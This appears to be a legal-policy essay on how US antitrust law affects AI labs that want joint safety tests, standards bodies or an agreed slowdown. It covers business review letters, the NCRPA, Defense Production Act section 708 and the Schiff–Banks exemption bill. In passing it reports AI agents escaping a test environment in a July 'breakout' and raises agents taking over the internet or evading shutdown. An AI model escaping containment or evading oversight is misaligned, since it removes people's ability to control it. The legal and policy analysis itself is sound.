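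A standards body has more freedom if nobody has to follow its advice. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a manufacturer sued because the institute had delayed certifying its new pump rod for oil wells. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the institute, partly because buyers were free to buy the rod without a certificate.

These cases help show when a common test becomes riskier. Suppose three labs develop a test that runs an AI agent 1,000 times in a closed environment and counts how often it escapes. If each lab publishes its count, customers can compare the models. If an independent body certifies every model with no more than one escape, and customers decide whether the certificate matters to them, the arrangement resembles the one in the oil case. If the labs promise each other not to release a model without a certificate, they have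 agreed to limit output.

The labs would face the most legal risk if they punished outsiders. For example, Google rents computing power to other AI developers. If it agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI not to rent to any developer with uncertified models, it would be in much the same position as the gas utilities.

### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to create a body of this kind, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea came from a proposal by Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for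 Frontier AI*, its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the accreditation of independent auditors, but nobody has yet said how it would enforce them.

The model is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers, which works under a federal statute. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and reviews its disciplinary decisions. Even that kind of statute gives only limited protection. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas brokers, without telling the brokers why or giving them a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange's duty to regulate its members did not excuse this. An AI authority without a statute would have even less protection if it told members to cut off a rival.

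A body that sets joint safety standards might get some protection from the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Under the Act, courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work by the rule of reason. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting the work, it owes actual rather than triple damages if it loses an antitrust suit. The protection covers developing and interpreting a standard and testing products against it. It does not cover fixing prices, dividing markets or exchanging commercial information that the standard does not reasonably require.

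To qualify, a body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow due process, offer appeals and work by consensus. The Act does not change how participating companies are treated, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could still owe triple damages for their conduct in a committee, even if the body itself owed less.

The authority may have trouble with openness and balance. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, its working group expects to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, although their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. The authority would decide which models count as frontier models, and the working group has not settled who may join. 李 also reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did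 more. The Justice Department sued the carmakers in the smog case even though they, too, had official encouragement.

### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, has argued that safety policies can be anticompetitive. A rule that applies equally to everyone can still favour the companies that wrote it. Suppose safety tests cost $5 million per model. That is 0.25% of the cost of a $2 billion model, but 25% of the cost of a start-up's $20 million model. Some people in the industry fear that the planned authority could become a barrier to entry in this way, especially for open-source developers. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also warned about a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

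The best reply is that a standard can also help newcomers compete. Andreessen Horowitz's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026) argues that small developers often cannot afford to build their own evaluation tools, so open, shared ones help them compete with large companies. The venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups and is suspicious of standards that incumbents write, so it has little reason to favour the leading labs. A standards body can also base testing requirements on a model's capabilities, so the start-up would not have to pay the $5 million if its model were too weak to be dangerous.

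Ball's objection is therefore a good reason to examine who sets the threshold and whether a cheaper test would work as well. It is a weaker argument against a safety policy that a lab adopts alone, though a lab with monopoly power could violate Section 2 by using safety as a pretext to exclude rivals.

### Waiting for official guidance

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines explaining how they would analyse collaborations among competitors. The guidelines described "safety zones", including one for most collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and advised businesses to review the statutes and case law instead (American Action Forum, *Guidance on Business Collaborations*, 2026).

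The DOJ and FTC had already withdrawn older health-care statements with a safe harbour for exchanging information, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). Companies in other industries had relied on that safe harbour too. It covered surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed, with none providing more than a quarter of any statistic. A survey of only three labs would not have qualified because it had too few contributors.

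On 23 February 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance. In the Justice Department announcement, Assefi said replacing the guidelines was "key to promoting certainty". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines and said the previous administration had done so "entirely out of spite and resentment". The agencies later extended the comment deadline from 24 April to 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026).

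Several submissions asked for safe harbours that would cover AI safety work. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, asked for one covering standards with objective technical and safety goals. Abbott would also allow labs to coordinate on preventing misuse, as long as safety was not a pretext for a cartel.

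Other proposals would leave out the leading labs, the companies that matter most. The International Center for Law & Economics asked the agencies to restore the 20% threshold and add a 25% threshold for joint research. The leading labs' combined market share would probably be well above both. Andreessen Horowitz wanted safe harbours for testing and for sharing reports of misuse, but not for companies with market power in concentrated industries. It thought exchanges about future prices, output or innovation plans should remain highly suspect.

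The attorneys general of 11 states, including California and New York, and the District of Columbia opposed industry-specific exceptions. According to Wiley Rein's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), they also argued that companies should not get automatic protection for exchanging information just because it is old, aggregated or passed through an intermediary. A lab could therefore follow generous federal guidance and still be sued in California.

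The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted, and do not appear to have published a draft since. In September, a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Ferguson wants new guidelines, but Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that he questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

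### A working procedure

Labs that want to develop the escape test now can reduce their risk by taking the following steps.

1. Before the first meeting, the labs write down what they want to achieve and why they need to do it together. "Develop a common test for agents escaping closed environments" is specific enough. "Coordinate on responsible development" is not.
2. Each lab sends safety researchers, and keeps away anyone who sets prices or schedules releases.
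3. An antitrust lawyer approves the agenda, attends every meeting and keeps minutes. If someone mentions prices, customers, training schedules or release dates, the lawyer stops the discussion. If it continues, the others leave and make sure that the minutes record it.
4. An independent third party holds the sensitive data and returns only what the project needs. It tells each lab its own score and publishes general findings about the test.
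5. Any developer can join if it meets published technical criteria, and can appeal if the group turns it down. Outsiders can use the finished test on the same terms as members.
6. Each lab decides alone whether to delay or change a model, without telling the others beforehand, and records its reasons. It remains free to test more strictly than the standard requires.

The third party is the easiest safeguard to overestimate. If only two labs take part and it publishes their average score, each can work out the other's score by doubling the average and subtracting its own. Abbott suggests anonymising data, controlling access and using "clean rooms", where only approved people can see the data. None of this helps if the third party tells labs when their rivals will release a model, because that is information the labs may not discuss with each other.

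In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request for an exemption a ruse and argue for structured safety talks until the US government takes the lead. The procedure above is similar, since it structures the talks and requires no exemption. Although the labs can use it to produce a good test, the last step leaves each of them free to keep racing, so anyone who wants a slowdown must also treat it as a stopgap.

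### Does legal uncertainty deter the labs?

Altman said on 14 September that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, and he was right about much of the joint safety work. Labs can publish research, warn each other about attacks and develop tests under existing law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks they have more room for such work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But if Altman meant that labs could promise each other not to release models above a threshold, that would carry much more legal risk.

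Felstead thinks legal uncertainty deters even lawful safety work, and quotes Anthropic as writing that clarity on antitrust "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Amodei asked for a waiver to cover some safety conversations.

Such statements are weak evidence, since a company that wants an exemption has a reason to say it needs one. The labs' actions are more informative. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but mainly ones already on the market. Felstead suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. That is possible, but a lab also has commercial and security reasons to keep an unreleased model from its closest rival.

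Mark Zuckerberg's refusal to join the calls for a slowdown is similarly hard to interpret. According to *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026), he cited liability and competition. But he also opposed a coordinated slowdown and new AI regulation, so he might well have stayed out even with a guarantee that nobody would sue.

Uncertainty does not seem to have been a strong deterrent. After the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, the labs evaluated each other's models, shared information about model copying and planned a standards authority. Andreessen Horowitz also says that large technology companies have often continued to collaborate despite the uncertainty, and that start-ups suffer more because they cannot afford to have lawyers assess every project. The class action of 18 September does not seem to have stopped the planned authority either;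 six days later, The Information described it as moving forward. A version with federal oversight had stalled earlier, but that was because a draft executive order lacked support within the administration.

The AI accidents of 2026 gave labs new reasons to cooperate, so they might have cooperated even more if the rules had been clear. They may also have chosen only projects their lawyers considered legally safe, in which case the public would not see the projects they avoided. On the public evidence, antitrust law probably affects how deeply labs cooperate more than whether they cooperate. No lab appears to have publicly identified a safety project that it abandoned on legal advice. One such example, with the lawyers' reasons, would be better evidence that antitrust law deters safety work than anything the labs have offered so far.

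## Permission US authorities can give under existing law

A lab that is unsure whether a joint project would break antitrust law can ask the government before starting it, and US law already offers several ways to do so. The weakest is a letter in which an agency states its own enforcement intentions. The strongest gives companies a defence against every antitrust plaintiff, including states and customers, but only if senior officials find that the agreement is necessary for national defence.

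### Business review letters

In a business review letter, the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The labs would describe their plan in writing and submit the relevant documents. The Antitrust Division would then investigate and reply that it does not intend to sue, that it does, or that it declines to say. The procedure covers only conduct that has not begun, so the labs could not use it to clear the talks that Lehane said had already been going on for weeks.

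A favourable business review letter from the Justice Department's Antitrust Division gives companies little protection. It states the Division's intentions on the day it is sent, and the department's rules leave the Division free to sue later. According to those rules, the Division has never brought criminal charges after a favourable letter if the company had disclosed everything, which would reassure executives worried about prison. But the department can change its policy. In 2015 it cleared new patent rules at the IEEE, an engineers' standards body, and in 2020, under a different administration, it issued a supplement that undercut the 2015 letter.

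The letter does not bind the FTC, state attorneys general, customers or courts. The department also publishes each request with its reply, so a plaintiff would have the labs' own description of the agreement.

Since the 1990s the department has aimed to answer requests about joint ventures and information exchanges within 60 to 90 days of receiving the documents it needs. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that replies often take months, which is too slow for AI research. But on 24 March 2020 the department promised to answer urgent pandemic requests within seven days, and by 4 April it had cleared five medical distributors to work together on supplying protective equipment.

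The business review procedure suits joint safety work well. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, notes that most requests concern joint ventures or information sharing. It recommended a letter for a defensive coalition formed around Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, partly to ensure the coalition did not become a front for a cartel. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November about agreements to slow AI down, several favoured business review letters. One thought a letter "well suited to the issue" but wished they had more confidence in today's agencies.

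Another of those experts objected to any guidance that weighs safety against lost competition, because *National Society of Professional Engineers* arguably rules this out and the agencies lack the expertise. The objection has less force against a letter, because the department does not have to find an arrangement lawful to say that it will not sue. It can decide to spend its resources elsewhere. But a letter written on that basis would not help the labs against a private plaintiff, who could still ask a court to apply the per se rule.

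### FTC advisory opinions

The FTC's equivalent is an advisory opinion. The commissioners can issue one if a question is new or important to the public, and their staff can answer other requests. The FTC has no fixed deadline for responding, and Just Security warns that this process can also take several months.

An opinion from the FTC's commissioners gives a company more assurance than a business review letter. If the commissioners change their minds, they must tell the company, and they will not act against it for what it had already done in good faith, provided it gave them all the relevant facts and stops promptly. A staff opinion includes no such promise. Neither kind of opinion protects the labs from the Justice Department, the states or private plaintiffs.

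The Commission ordinarily refuses to advise on conduct it is already investigating. In September it opened a broad investigation into the safety practices of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Raw Story. The scope is unclear, but the Commission might refuse to answer the two companies' questions about their safety work while the investigation continues.

### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

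Labs do not need anyone's approval under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), which dates from 1984. Companies that sign a written agreement to form a joint venture have 90 days to tell the Justice Department and the FTC who they are and what the venture is for. The government then publishes a notice, normally within 30 days.

A qualifying venture gets the same protections that the 2004 Act gives standards bodies. Courts judge it under the rule of reason, and after notification it is liable for actual rather than triple damages. In a joint venture, these protections also cover the member companies. Both apply to claims under state antitrust law, so the NCRPA protects the labs from more plaintiffs than a letter from a federal agency does. Plaintiffs can still sue and seek injunctions.

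Felstead quotes the definition of a joint venture, which includes experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. A joint test of whether agents can escape from a closed environment would easily fit this definition. Felstead also noticed that although the definition does not require a contract, the clause that guarantees the rule of reason protects only those "making or performing a contract".

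Just Security argues that labs will generally be unable to use the NCRPA, because formal contracts often don't suit such fast-moving research. This is convincing when engineers are warning each other about an attack in progress, but less so for a planned test that will run for months, because the labs' lawyers could write a short contract before it began.

The exclusions rule out a slowdown. A joint venture under the Act does not include an agreement that

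- restricts how a member markets, distributes or provides its products;
- restricts what a member produces outside the venture;
- divides a market among competitors;
- restricts a member's other research and development, unless this is reasonably needed to stop members from misusing each other's proprietary information.

The last exclusion is the most damaging because it covers agreements to do less research and development, which includes training new models. Labs might avoid the first two exclusions by arguing that a model still in training is not yet a product. The Act does not make an excluded agreement illegal, but leaves it exposed to the per se rule and triple damages. Filing a notification would not change this, and would make the agreement's existence public.

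### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President mobilise private industry for national defence. Under section 708, competitors can make "voluntary agreements" with each other if the government initiates and supervises them.

1. The President, or a Senate-confirmed official to whom the President has delegated the power, finds that conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes.
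2. That official invites companies to develop an agreement at meetings announced at least seven days ahead. A government official chairs them, the Justice Department and the FTC take part, and someone keeps a full transcript.
3. The sponsoring official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
4. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, finds in writing that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably achieve the purpose, and that it could not reasonably be achieved without one.
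5. The agreement takes effect for up to five years. The Justice Department and the FTC monitor it, and the sponsoring official or the Attorney General can change or end it.

In return, the companies get a defence to civil and criminal actions under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. It covers what they do at official meetings to develop the agreement and what they do to carry it out. They have to prove that they followed the rules and stayed within the agreement's terms. They lose the defence if the plaintiff shows that they acted in order to violate antitrust law.

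The government last used the procedure on a large scale during the pandemic. President Trump delegated the power on 27 March 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) met with companies in May, and an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies took effect on 17 August. The agreement was only a framework, and the first detailed plan under it, for protective equipment, followed in December, more than eight months after the delegation.

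The pandemic agreement was meant to get more supplies to hospitals, whereas a slowdown would reduce output. Section 708 does not expressly limit voluntary agreements to raising output, and the Act defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. An official who believed Amodei's warning that AI agents could take over the internet could reasonably classify a slowdown as national defence. But the Act as a whole aims to ensure that the country can produce what it needs, and a judge might conclude that Congress never meant it to cover an agreement to produce less. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

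### State-supervised conduct

A state can also shield companies from federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) that the Sherman Act does not prohibit restrictions on competition that a state itself imposes. To keep prices up, California had required raisin growers to put about 70% of their standard crop into pools controlled by a state programme. The Court allowed the programme even though more than 90% of the state's raisins were sold outside California. The decision is useful to anyone planning a slowdown because the programme deliberately limited output.

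Private companies can share this immunity if they pass the two-part test in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). The state must clearly express a policy of restricting competition, and it must actively supervise what the companies do. California had let wine producers set the prices at which wholesalers resold their wine, and punished wholesalers who charged less. The state's policy was clear enough, but it never reviewed whether the prices were reasonable, so the arrangement had no immunity.

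Later cases tightened the supervision requirement. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), state officials had the power to reject rates that insurers set jointly, but in some states they barely reviewed the rates. The Court held that having this power does not count as supervision unless officials use it. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board made up mostly of practising dentists had ordered people who were not dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court said a supervisor must review the substance of a decision, be able to veto or change it, and not compete in the market itself.

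To use this route, labs would need a state law that authorises them to agree on limits, and an agency that can judge whether a given limit makes sense. No state appears to have passed such a law. California's 2025 frontier AI statute requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not authorise agreements between them. Setting up the supervision could also take a long time. Two hospital groups in Tennessee and Virginia applied in early 2016 to merge under state supervision and could not complete the merger until early 2018.

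### Why encouragement is not enough

*United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) is the main warning to companies that rely on informal support from officials. In the early 1930s, small refiners' cheap surplus petrol was pushing down prices everywhere. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act, companies could get antitrust immunity if the President approved an industry code. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, asked an oil industry committee to help stabilise the market. In 1935 the major oil companies each bought up the surplus of one or more small refiners. Federal officials knew a good deal about the programme, but the companies never got formal approval for it.

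The Justice Department prosecuted them, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of twelve companies and five individuals. The Court held that they would have had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" or "tacitly approved" their conduct, because Congress had specified one way to get immunity and "none other would suffice". The decision is also a main source of the per se rule against price-fixing.

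The Justice Department prosecuted the oil companies even though an official in the same administration had asked for their help. A lab therefore cannot count on the goodwill of one part of the government to prevent prosecution by another.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and a group of AI executives signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The signatories included Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and posted it on his social media site.

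Singh (2026), in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, sets out its terms. Each company is to

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in training and in use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, so that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- bring in an external auditor or evaluator to assess them independently;
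- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the auditors' reports.

In the accord, the companies also promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". They say it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, and that they are committed to the steps whether or not the law requires them.

None of these terms limits how fast a lab trains, how much computing power it uses or when it releases a model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which is nearly the opposite of pacing. Amodei said at the White House that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which is presumably about the same document, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a voluntary path towards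 a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Trump also said that the accord "really is a form of protection", according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). He may have meant protection for the public, but the accord does not protect the companies from antitrust law, because a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a document. The President did help initiate the accord, which is one of section 708's requirements. But neither Singh nor Rugaber and colleagues mention a finding of a threat to national defence, a certificate or a statement by the Attorney General. Without those, the companies are in the same position as the oil companies that had Ickes's encouragement but no approved code.

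The signatures did not restrain the administration either. On the evening of the signing, Vice President JD Vance suggested that the Justice Department and the FTC could still act against companies whose products were unsafe, Raw Story reported. News of the FTC's investigation came out the next day.

The accord may still help the labs somewhat in court. A lab can take each of the four steps alone, so plaintiffs have little to attack. If plaintiffs cite the labs' regular meetings as an opportunity to conspire, the labs can offer the innocent explanation that they had publicly promised the President to meet and discuss safety. That promise would not excuse an agreement about release dates made at one of those meetings.

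### The routes compared

| Route | Who decides | Time | What it gives | What it leaves open | Could it cover an agreed slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Often months; days in the pandemic | A statement that the department does not intend to sue | FTC, states, private suits; a change of mind | Only in theory |
| FTC advisory opinion | FTC commissioners or staff | Often months | From commissioners, a promise not to act over good-faith reliance | Justice Department, states, private suits | Only in theory |
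| NCRPA notification | Nobody; the labs file a notice | Notice within 90 days of signing | Rule of reason and single damages, also under state law | Injunctions, single damages | No |
| Section 708 agreement | President or delegate, and Attorney General | Almost five months in the pandemic, longer for a detailed plan | A defence to federal and state antitrust claims | Conduct outside the agreement | Possibly |
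| State supervision | A state legislature and agency | Perhaps years | Immunity from federal antitrust law | Possibly other states' laws | Possibly, after a new state law |
| White House accord | Nobody with power to exempt | Already signed | No legal protection | Everything | No |

Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that labs have more room than the waiver debate suggests because several avenues already exist, with different degrees of protection and oversight. For joint tests and research, labs can combine an NCRPA notification with a business review letter. The notification protects them against plaintiffs whom the letter does not bind. Most of the experts the Chamber consulted also saw no need for an exemption. But the routes that labs can start themselves do not cover a slowdown, which requires a president or a state legislature that wants one.

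### Four labs and a cap on training compute

Suppose four labs each use 100 units of computing power for training and plan to use 160 six months from now. They want to agree that none will go above 110 during that time. They intend to start on 1 July 2027 and begin preparing in early January.

The labs could argue that the cap does not restrict output, because computing power is an input and each lab remains free to build a better model with less of it. A court would probably reject this argument, since the labs adopted the cap to slow the improvement of their products. Suppliers of computing power could also sue, because the Sherman Act covers agreements among buyers as well as sellers. The Supreme Court applied it to buyers in *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), where refiners had agreed on what to pay for sugar beets.

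If four labs each buy 50 fewer units of computing power, suppliers lose sales of 200 units. At $20 million a unit, half of it profit, suppliers lose $2 billion in profit, or $6 billion once damages are tripled. Nvidia might not want to sue its best customers, but a smaller cloud company with empty data centres might.

The labs could discuss the cap at one of the meetings they promised to hold, but the accord would not protect any agreement they reached there from an antitrust suit, and the plaintiff would also ask for the minutes of the meeting.

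**A letter or an advisory opinion.** If the labs filed a complete request for either in January, they might have an answer by April, probably a refusal. According to Law360, the administration has already dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging". Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, California's attorney general and the subscribers in *Buist* could still go to court, and the labs' request would prove the agreement.

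**The NCRPA.** The cap does not qualify under the Act because it restricts each lab's own research and development. The labs could still use the Act for the plan's joint research on how to measure training compute without revealing what a lab is training, but they would have to keep that project separate from the cap. If the contract for the measurement project also set the limit of 110 units, a plaintiff would argue that the labs were using the measurements to enforce a cartel.

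**State supervision.** California could pass a law letting the labs propose a cap and requiring a state agency to approve, change or reject it. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect at once, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. The agency would have to decide for itself whether 110 is the right number, so it would need staff who understand training runs and do not work for a lab. If it did this, the cap might well survive a federal antitrust suit. Texas might still sue under its own antitrust law, and someone would probably argue that California was unconstitutionally burdening interstate commerce, although that argument failed against the raisin programme.

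**Section 708** is the route most likely to hold, if the administration wants it to. The Secretary of Commerce, for example, could sponsor the agreement, because a 2012 executive order delegated that power to several department heads. At the pandemic's pace, a process that began on 4 January would produce an agreement by 27 May. If the cap were left to a detailed plan of action, it would not be ready before September, so the labs should ask for the number of units to be written into the agreement itself.

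The Attorney General would have the hardest finding to write. Sacks would say that no agreement is needed because each lab can slow down by itself. But in the two-lab game, a lab that slows down while its rival races gets the worst payoff, and the labs' conduct since June gives some support to this. A second objection is that the labs could agree to something milder, such as longer tests before release. To answer it, the Attorney General would need evidence that the danger arises during training, before any release. The July breakout by OpenAI's agents is some evidence of this, because they were taking a test at the time.

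An approved agreement would not protect the labs from all antitrust liability. The defence covers only the cap of 110 units of training compute, so a side agreement to hold back a finished model would be open to the per se rule and triple damages. The labs would also have to prove that they followed the procedure. Opponents could ask a court to set the agreement aside, arguing that the Act does not allow an agreement to produce less. If the Attorney General ended the agreement in the third month, the labs would lose the defence for anything they did afterwards to maintain the cap.

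The Act does help with liability for breach of contract, which antitrust lawyers might overlook. Labs often commit years ahead to buying computing power, and a cap could leave them unable to use what they had ordered. Section 708 provides a defence to a breach of contract claim if the breach resulted mainly from carrying out a voluntary agreement in an emergency. The defence does not apply merely because a lab finds the cap inconvenient.

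Timing is a further risk because Section 708 protects companies while they develop an agreement that the President has initiated, but the four labs in this example had already chosen their cap in private. A plaintiff could sue over that earlier understanding even if the government later approved the same cap. The labs should therefore ask the government to start the process before they discuss a figure with each other, and petitioning immunity covers that request.

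## Writing a new exemption or a legal duty to slow down

Under existing law, labs that want to agree on a slowdown need a president or a state legislature that wants one too. Congress could change that in two ways. It could pass an antitrust exemption, a law that puts specified conduct outside competition law, so that the labs could agree on a limit among themselves. Or it could require every lab to slow down.

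### Permission or obligation

Companies that obey a binding duty are not conspiring, because they have not agreed on anything. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), in which landlords in Berkeley, California, argued that the city's rent caps amounted to price-fixing. The Court held that the city had imposed the caps by itself, and that landlords do not enter into an agreement merely by obeying the law.

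If a statute made every lab wait 60 days before using a new model in its own research, the labs would all slow down at the same time, and their customers would have no conspiracy to sue over. But the statute would protect only what it required, so if three labs promised each other to wait 90 days, it would not cover their agreement to wait the extra 30.

An exemption would allow labs to coordinate a slowdown but would not require them to, so it would not change Zuckerberg's refusal to join one. A legal duty to slow down would bind Meta and any newcomer that reached the frontier.

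A duty is much harder to write than an exemption. Nobody has to use an exemption, so Congress can leave the labs to decide which models are too dangerous. A law that can stop a company from training a model needs a threshold clear enough for the company to know when the law applies. It also needs an authority that can judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, and penalties large enough to deter violations.

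The two-lab example shows roughly how large the fine must be. A lab gains 2 by racing while its rival paces (5 instead of 3) and 1 by racing while its rival races (1 instead of 0). If the authority catches every lab that races, any fine worth more than 2 makes pacing the better choice in both cases. If it catches only half of them, the fine must exceed 4. An exemption changes these payoffs only if the labs write penalties into their own contract.

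Congress may be slow to pass either. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. The closest precedent for an exemption is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies warn each other about hackers. Congress passed it 20 months after the antitrust agencies said publicly that they did not object to such warnings.

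### How much the labs have asked for

In September, Amodei requested a "narrow waiver" for safety conversations. Read literally, it would cover only information sharing. Labs could compare test results and discuss whether a common limit would help, but a promise to keep to that limit would still be an agreement under Section 1.

Other accounts describe a larger request. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Amodei wanted permission for rivals to coordinate a slower pace, and Law360 also described the companies' request as broad. Amodei's plan supports both readings because it includes joint limits on the rate of progress as well as common safety standards. A legislator willing to protect conversations between the labs should therefore ask whether that would satisfy them.

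### The Schiff–Banks bill

The bill closest to the labs' request is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105 in the Senate, H.R. 9914 in the House). Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with a bipartisan pair in the House, Bob Latta and George Whitesides. That was two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in, but Latta had already offered a version in June.

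The bill would cover a slowdown, although its opening lines describe it as being about sharing information on the risks of frontier models. One clause protects companies that exchange information or assistance about a listed risk. Another protects companies that agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI to reduce such a risk.

The listed risks are

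- theft, distillation or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above;
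- vulnerability to unauthorised access that could lead to any of the above or that benefits one of the four countries.

An agent that escapes from a test environment would fit the clause on oversight. To be protected, the three labs that promised to release nothing before March would first have to describe the risk and the extent of the restriction in writing to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. They would not have to wait for an answer, whereas companies planning a large merger must usually wait 30 days after notifying the government.

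In court, the labs would have to show it was more likely than not that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. Under the bill's definition, any other purpose could play no more than an insubstantial part. Because the labs would carry the burden of proof, a plaintiff could probably get past a motion to dismiss and demand their emails. If an executive had written that the pause would also reduce the company's computing costs, the labs might lose their protection.

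The bill's clause on information sharing does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information, but these exclusions do not apply to the clause that allows labs to limit the training of dangerous AI. The drafters may have thought that nobody could fix prices for the exclusive purpose of safety. However, if the leading labs agreed to boycott developers with uncertified models by denying them computing power, they could argue that the second clause allowed it because they were limiting the training of dangerous AI.

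Earlier versions protected the labs less. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) required notice to the FTC as well as the Attorney General. Either could end the protection by determining that the labs were acting in bad faith or were otherwise unreasonably anticompetitive. Latta's amendment, like the one that Schiff and Banks filed in the Congressional Record on 13 July, protected exchanges of information to coordinate a delay. The bill of 23 July protects the actual agreement to delay and gives the FTC no role. The Attorney General can still ask a court to stop labs that fail to prove their purpose, or whose agreement would probably make AI more dangerous overall.

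The sponsors tried to put the exemption into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Neither that version nor the separate bills appear to have become law by early December. Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 expire with the current Congress, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

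### Amodei's November principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legal duty, and none of his five principles for legislation is an antitrust exemption. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises them as follows.

1. A lab assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and discloses serious incidents.
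2. The government or licensed third parties test models, and can block training as well as release.
3. A lab admits embedded evaluators.
4. A lab waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. A lab may not train or deploy a model above a set level of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The last two would directly slow down the labs. Amodei recommends that the wait last 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait is meant to keep recursive self-improvement "from accelerating out of control".

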